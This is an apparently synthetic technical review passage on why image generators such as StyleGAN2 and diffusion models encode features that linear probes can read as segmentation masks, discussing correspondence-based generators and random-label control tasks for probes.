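A network may not need to generate good images for its features to be useful for segmentation. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* describes MDM, whose developers argued that realistic images require fine texture while segmentation depends more on coarse structure. They therefore changed the training goal. The resulting network could not generate images, but its features worked well for segmentation.

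Scale and data mainly affect the range of scenes a model can segment. Stable Diffusion's vast and varied training set helps it with paintings and X-rays. Meng and colleagues also got better masks from stronger generators, but those generators differ from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in architecture and training data as well as size. The basic effect doesn't require scale, since Baranchuk and colleagues' diffusion models were each trained on a single category.

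Those models had no text either, so captions do not explain why the segments are readable. Text supplies the names and lets the user choose the classes. In examples from *Seg4Diff*, the attention maps of the empty padding tokens divide a picture into sensible regions without any class names. In *GeoCore-9B* (2026), a linear layer on a frozen generator of satellite images, with an empty prompt, reached an mIoU of 0.466 on one test, higher than a DINOv3 network trained on satellite images. The generator was trained with captions, however, so an empty prompt does not remove their influence on its weights.

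## Why a generator would come to encode segments

Readable segments form in generators trained with and without a discriminator, and with and without captions, so neither a discriminator nor captions can explain them. Tritrong and colleagues hypothesised that a GAN has to learn the structure of objects to synthesise them correctly. Tracing what information reaches each pixel can make this idea more exact for a convolutional generator.

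### One rule for every position

ProgressiveGAN is the simplest case because its latent code enters only at the first layer. That layer has separate weights for each position in its 4 × 4 grid. Every later convolution uses the same weights at all positions and combines only neighbouring values.

For a 1024 × 1024 image, the last two convolutions compute each pixel from a 5 × 5 block of positions, which comes from a 3 × 3 block of the 512 × 512 map. The corresponding block in earlier maps is never larger than 5 × 5, so a pixel's colour depends on at most 25 of the 1,024 positions in the finished 32 × 32 map.

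If two of these 5 × 5 blocks contain the same numbers, the later layers will draw the same patch of image at the centre of both, except near the edges of the picture, where the convolutions also take in the zeros that pad the grid. For one patch to become pillow and the other wall, the blocks have to differ. So by the 32 × 32 map, the information about what to draw must already be at or near the place where the object will appear.

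StyleGAN's later layers also receive styles and noise, but a style applies equally to every position and the noise is random, so neither can indicate where a sofa should go.

By the same argument, the classes should be easiest to read from the middle layers, which is where Xu and Zheng, and also Tritrong and colleagues, found them. The coarsest feature maps cannot trace an object's outline, and the last layers need to encode little more than colours, which may be identical for a white pillow and a white wall.

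The code need not be linear. Suppose two channels can each be 1 or −1, and the generator draws a bed where they are equal and a wall where they differ. A later layer could tell bed from wall with its nonlinear step, but a linear probe could not, because any weighted sum of the channels has opposite values at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are both bed. A linear code is still convenient, because every convolution begins with weighted sums, so a class stored along one direction is available to the next layer in a single step.

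The code does not have to match human categories, because the later layers only need information about what to draw. A white fridge and a white stove could share most of their code, while leather and fabric sofas could have different codes. The code could also be spread over a block of positions, so that no single pixel's vector is enough to identify the object.

Drawing images is also not the only route to such features, as MoCo's results on parts of faces showed.

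### Colours as weighted sums

StyleGAN2 has a more specific feature that might explain the linearity. At each resolution, a colour layer computes weighted sums of the channels, and the generator enlarges and adds the results. Karras and colleagues use bilinear enlargement, which is itself linear, so apart from constants the image is

u₁(C₁x₁) + u₂(C₂x₂) + … + u₉(C₉x₉)

for the nine resolutions from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024. Here xᵢ is the last feature map at each resolution, uᵢ enlarges it to full size, and Cᵢ is a table of weights with three rows, one per colour. Xu and Zheng's linear extractor has the same form, with one row per class.

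The match is approximate, because the colour layers use only the last map at each resolution. Together, these maps supply 3,040 of the 5,568 numbers in a pixel's feature vector. The colour layers' weights also change from image to image, because each style rescales the columns of Cᵢ, while the extractor's weights stay fixed.

The architecture therefore guarantees that weighted sums of the features give the colours of an image, but not that they give its semantic classes. For example, this guarantee doesn't directly help to distinguish a nose from a cheek of the same colour.

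Style modulation could indirectly encourage a generator to encode segments. A style acts equally at all positions, so the simplest way to recolour one region is to have a direction in the features that is high there and low elsewhere. For example, if one channel is 1 on hair and 0 elsewhere, and another is 1 on skin and 0 elsewhere, a style can turn black hair blond without changing the skin by rescaling the hair channel's colour weights. A linear probe needs the same kind of direction to identify a region. This mechanism is plausible, but it is an inference from the design rather than an experimental result.

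ProgressiveGAN offers a partial test of whether the sum over resolutions is the main source of linearity. Its finished generator has no such sum, only a single colour layer at the end, which takes 16 channels as input. The original StyleGAN also lacks the sum. If the sum were the main source, a linear extractor should fall further behind a nonlinear one on these two generators than on StyleGAN2. Across faces, bedrooms and churches, Xu and Zheng found average shortfalls of 2.7% for ProgressiveGAN, 5.3% for StyleGAN and 2.6% for StyleGAN2. ProgressiveGAN does about as well as StyleGAN2, so the sum does not seem to be necessary.

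StyleGAN's larger shortfall needs another explanation. One possibility is its normalisation step, which rescales each channel separately in every image. This can destroy information about the channels' relative sizes, which is why Karras and colleagues removed the step from StyleGAN2. The rescaling could make it harder for one fixed set of weights to suit all images.

ProgressiveGAN is not a clean comparison, however, because of how it grows during training. Each resolution serves as the output for a while, with its own linear colour layer. As Karras and colleagues add the next resolution, they blend the two outputs:

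(1 − α) · u(C_old x_old) + α · C_new x_new

The weight α rises from 0 to 1 while the discriminator processes 800,000 real photographs. During this period, the image is a sum of two linear colour maps, much as in StyleGAN2. The colour layers for the smaller sizes then disappear, but the features they shaped may keep some of their linear structure.

Two generators from the StyleGAN2 study would make a better test. Karras and colleagues trained both on faces with the same type of discriminator, one with neither growth nor a sum over resolutions, and the other with the sum. Their images were similar in quality, with an FID of 3.58 without the sum and 3.31 with it. Fitting the linear extractor to both generators would show how much the sum contributes.

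### Categories, places on an object, or colours

The features could encode several different things and still give good masks. They might encode object categories such as nose and bed. They might encode places on an object, such as "two thirds of the way down the middle of the face", from which a probe can put together a nose. Or they might encode colours and textures that happen to differ between classes. These accounts make different predictions:

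| Test | Object categories | Places on an object | Colours and textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random shape drawn on one face | Does not carry over to other faces | Carries over | Carries over only if the area looks distinctive |
| Bedrooms with different layouts | Good masks | Poor masks, because few points correspond | Good masks where materials differ |
| Rare items such as hats | Good masks, given enough labelled examples | Confusion with whatever is usually in that place | Poor masks if the items vary in appearance |
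| The same shapes in new colours | Mask stays the same | Mask stays the same | Mask changes |

Tritrong and colleagues' random shapes carried over to other faces and stretched as the head turned. This favours the view that the generator's features encode places on an object rather than categories. Categories could explain the result only if they were much finer than any list of facial parts, and the two views would then be hard to tell apart.

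In bedroom images, the corners of one pillow can be matched with those of another, but a spot in the middle of one room's wall has no counterpart in another room. The linear extractor still labels walls about as well as it labels most parts of a face, so the features must include something that wall pixels share across rooms. This could be a category or a typical appearance, such as a large flat surface.

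The results for rare items are mixed. The features of hat pixels were more similar to those of hair or background pixels than to one another, as we would expect if the features mainly encoded position on the head. But *HandsOff* segmented glasses and hats much better when more of the labelled faces included them, so the features also distinguish these items from what usually appears in the same places.

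Colour and texture alone are the least convincing explanation. The same set of weights labels both black and blond hair as hair, and it separates noses from cheeks of the same colour. This explanation could be tested directly by fitting the extractor to ordinary images, changing only the fine styles, and checking whether the masks change.

A generator could encode places without making the parts linearly readable. For example, a single channel might rise steadily from −1 on one cheek, through about 0 at the nose, to 1 on the other cheek. A linear score from that channel can only rise or fall along this line, so it cannot be high on both cheeks and low on the nose. If another channel is high near the nose and low elsewhere, one weight on it is enough to separate the nose from the cheeks. The features would need many such channels, each marking a different area. A weighted sum could then outline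 almost any region, including a meaningless one.

### Generators organised around correspondence

Mu, De Mello and colleagues (2022), in *CoordGAN*, built a generator that draws each image from an explicit map of places on the object. The map starts as a regular grid in which every position contains its own coordinates. A small network combines each pair of coordinates with a "structure code" and returns new coordinates, which bends the grid to fit, for example, a turned head. A separate "texture code" sets the styles. If C₁ and C₂ are the maps of two images, the point in the second image that corresponds to point p in the first is

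q = argmin ‖C₁(p) − C₂(q)‖²

It is the point whose coordinates are closest to those of p. Training uses no labels, but it adds several losses to the usual one. One penalises changes in shape when only the texture code changes. Another uses the maps to warp one image onto a second and penalises any remaining difference.

Mu and colleagues trained an encoder to estimate the map for photographs. They then copied the labels of one photograph to the corresponding points of others, without training a classifier. For comparison, they also copied labels between the points whose features in other networks were most similar. The table gives the mean IoU in percent, averaged over five labelled photographs.

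| Source of the matches | Faces, 6 classes | Faces, detailed parts | Cars, 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | 39.48 | 11.05 | 11.07 |
| MoCo, trained on ImageNet | 36.19 | 10.00 | 9.53 |
| Encoder for a trained StyleGAN2 | 48.50 | 20.36 | 10.77 |
| CoordGAN | 52.25 | 23.78 | 13.23 |

CoordGAN's map has only two numbers per position, so a point's location on the face is enough to recover a good share of the labels. Every method scores low on cars. A car seen from the front shares almost no visible points with one seen from behind, and no map can match points that appear in only one image.

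These results show that a generator can draw faces from a correspondence map. They are weaker evidence that an ordinary generator contains one, because Mu and colleagues built the map into the architecture and trained for it. When they supplied the map only to the first layer instead of several, it captured mainly coarse structure such as viewpoint, and the score on six classes fell to 48.59. The constraints also seem to make the images less realistic. For faces, the FID was 16.16, compared with 8.21 for StyleGAN2.

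Peebles, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *GAN-Supervised Dense Visual Alignment*, worked with ordinary StyleGAN2 generators trained on unaligned photographs. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate an image from a random latent code w.
2. Generate a second image that takes its first few styles from a shared code c and the rest from w. The early styles roughly control pose and the later ones texture, so the second image should show, for example, a cat with the same fur in a standard pose.
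3. Train another network to warp the first image onto the second.
4. Adjust c during this training, so that the standard pose is one that most images can reach by warping.

The trained network can warp real photographs to the standard pose, matching every point in one photograph to a point in another. On many object categories, the method nearly doubled the accuracy of earlier unsupervised methods at matching marked points. When matches had to be accurate to within two pixels, the method sometimes beat supervised methods by a wide margin.

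This is more direct evidence about ordinary generators. The later styles do not specify where a cat's ears are, yet they can give the ears similar fur in both poses, so the feature maps must mark the ears in a way that the later layers can use in either pose. This evidence also shows that such correspondence does not depend on aligned training photographs.

But the matches also depend on the warping network, which is trained with a loss that compares images through the features of a recognition network. Horses and cars vary so much in pose that Peebles and colleagues used four standard poses for each. Each of their eight image collections shows a single kind of object, so the results do not extend to bedrooms, which have no standard pose.

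Correspondence within a generator can also be imperfect. Karras and colleagues noticed that in the original StyleGAN, teeth and eyes could stay fixed in the picture as the head turned, then jump to a new position. Those details partly followed the image grid instead of the face. The researchers attributed this to progressive growing, which StyleGAN2 does not use.

The results for faces are best explained by the generator encoding where each patch lies on an object, while the results for bedrooms suggest it encodes something closer to categories or materials. One generator may well encode both, since it needs any information that determines how a patch should look.

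### Random labels as a control

Much of this evidence comes from probes, and a probe can score well for the wrong reason. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in a language network called ELMo. Their probes predicted whether each word in a sentence was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random type that it kept wherever it appeared. These labels have no grammatical meaning, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

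Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity". A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the nonlinear probe could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. This supports the preference for linear probes on GANs, though the linear probe also memorised a great deal.

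The control can also change how layers compare. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Neither Xu and Zheng nor Tritrong and colleagues ran such a control when they compared a generator's layers, so their finding that the middle layers are the most informative could partly reflect how easy those layers are to fit.

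A control for images needs a different design, because pixels do not repeat from image to image as words do between sentences. Positions do repeat, at least in aligned faces. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two controls for position in a language model. Its probes predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will make an intervention succeed. One control gives all states at the same point in the chain the same random label, so a probe can learn only position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same point. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases in the main analysis, so they were detecting more than position.

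Both controls would be easy to apply to a generator. One could divide the image into squares, give each square a random class, and train the linear extractor on those labels. One could also swap labels between faces at each pixel, so that the centre of the image is still usually labelled nose but the labels no longer match the particular face. If the extractor did much better with the real labels, it would have to be using information about the individual face. Bhattad and colleagues' left-right swap was a weaker control with a similar purpose.

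Some researchers object to random labels as a test. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), such a task is unlike a natural one because the best model for it simply memorises the vocabulary. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that features cannot contain the information needed for random labels. Its own method scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one, although other tests had indicated that it was the most selective method compared. Features that identify each word can support any labelling of words, even a random one.

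Tritrong and colleagues' random shapes illustrate this objection. The probe learned labels with no meaning, which would count against it if the experiment were treated as a control task. But the labeled regions moved with the face, so a probe's success with arbitrary labels can be evidence about the features. Low selectivity also doesn't prove that the information is missing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it leaves open whether the probe used relevant structure or something incidental.

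### Untrained networks and unused information

The test on an untrained generator, which is still missing for GANs, is a different kind of control because it keeps the real labels and replaces the features. Hewitt and Liang consider the two kinds of control complementary.

Supporters of the linear account can point to Xu and Zheng's results with only 1 to 16 labelled images. Hewitt and Liang mention an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which limiting the training data helped to separate trained networks from random ones, since a probe can learn a general rule from fewer examples than it needs to memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's own tests, less training data also raised selectivity for word types. By this reasoning, Xu and Zheng's results with few labels are better evidence about the features than their higher scores with 51,200. The argument is weaker for faces, where even one labelled example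 can teach a probe roughly where the nose is in every image.

Neither control can establish that the generator uses the information the probe finds. The shared-weights argument gives some evidence that it does, because the later layers have to use nearby features to distinguish a tree from a wall, but it doesn't show which features they use.

Identifying them requires an intervention. Bau and colleagues ablated sets of channels rather than the directions found by a linear probe. Chen and colleagues tested a probe's directions, but in Stable Diffusion, which is not a GAN.
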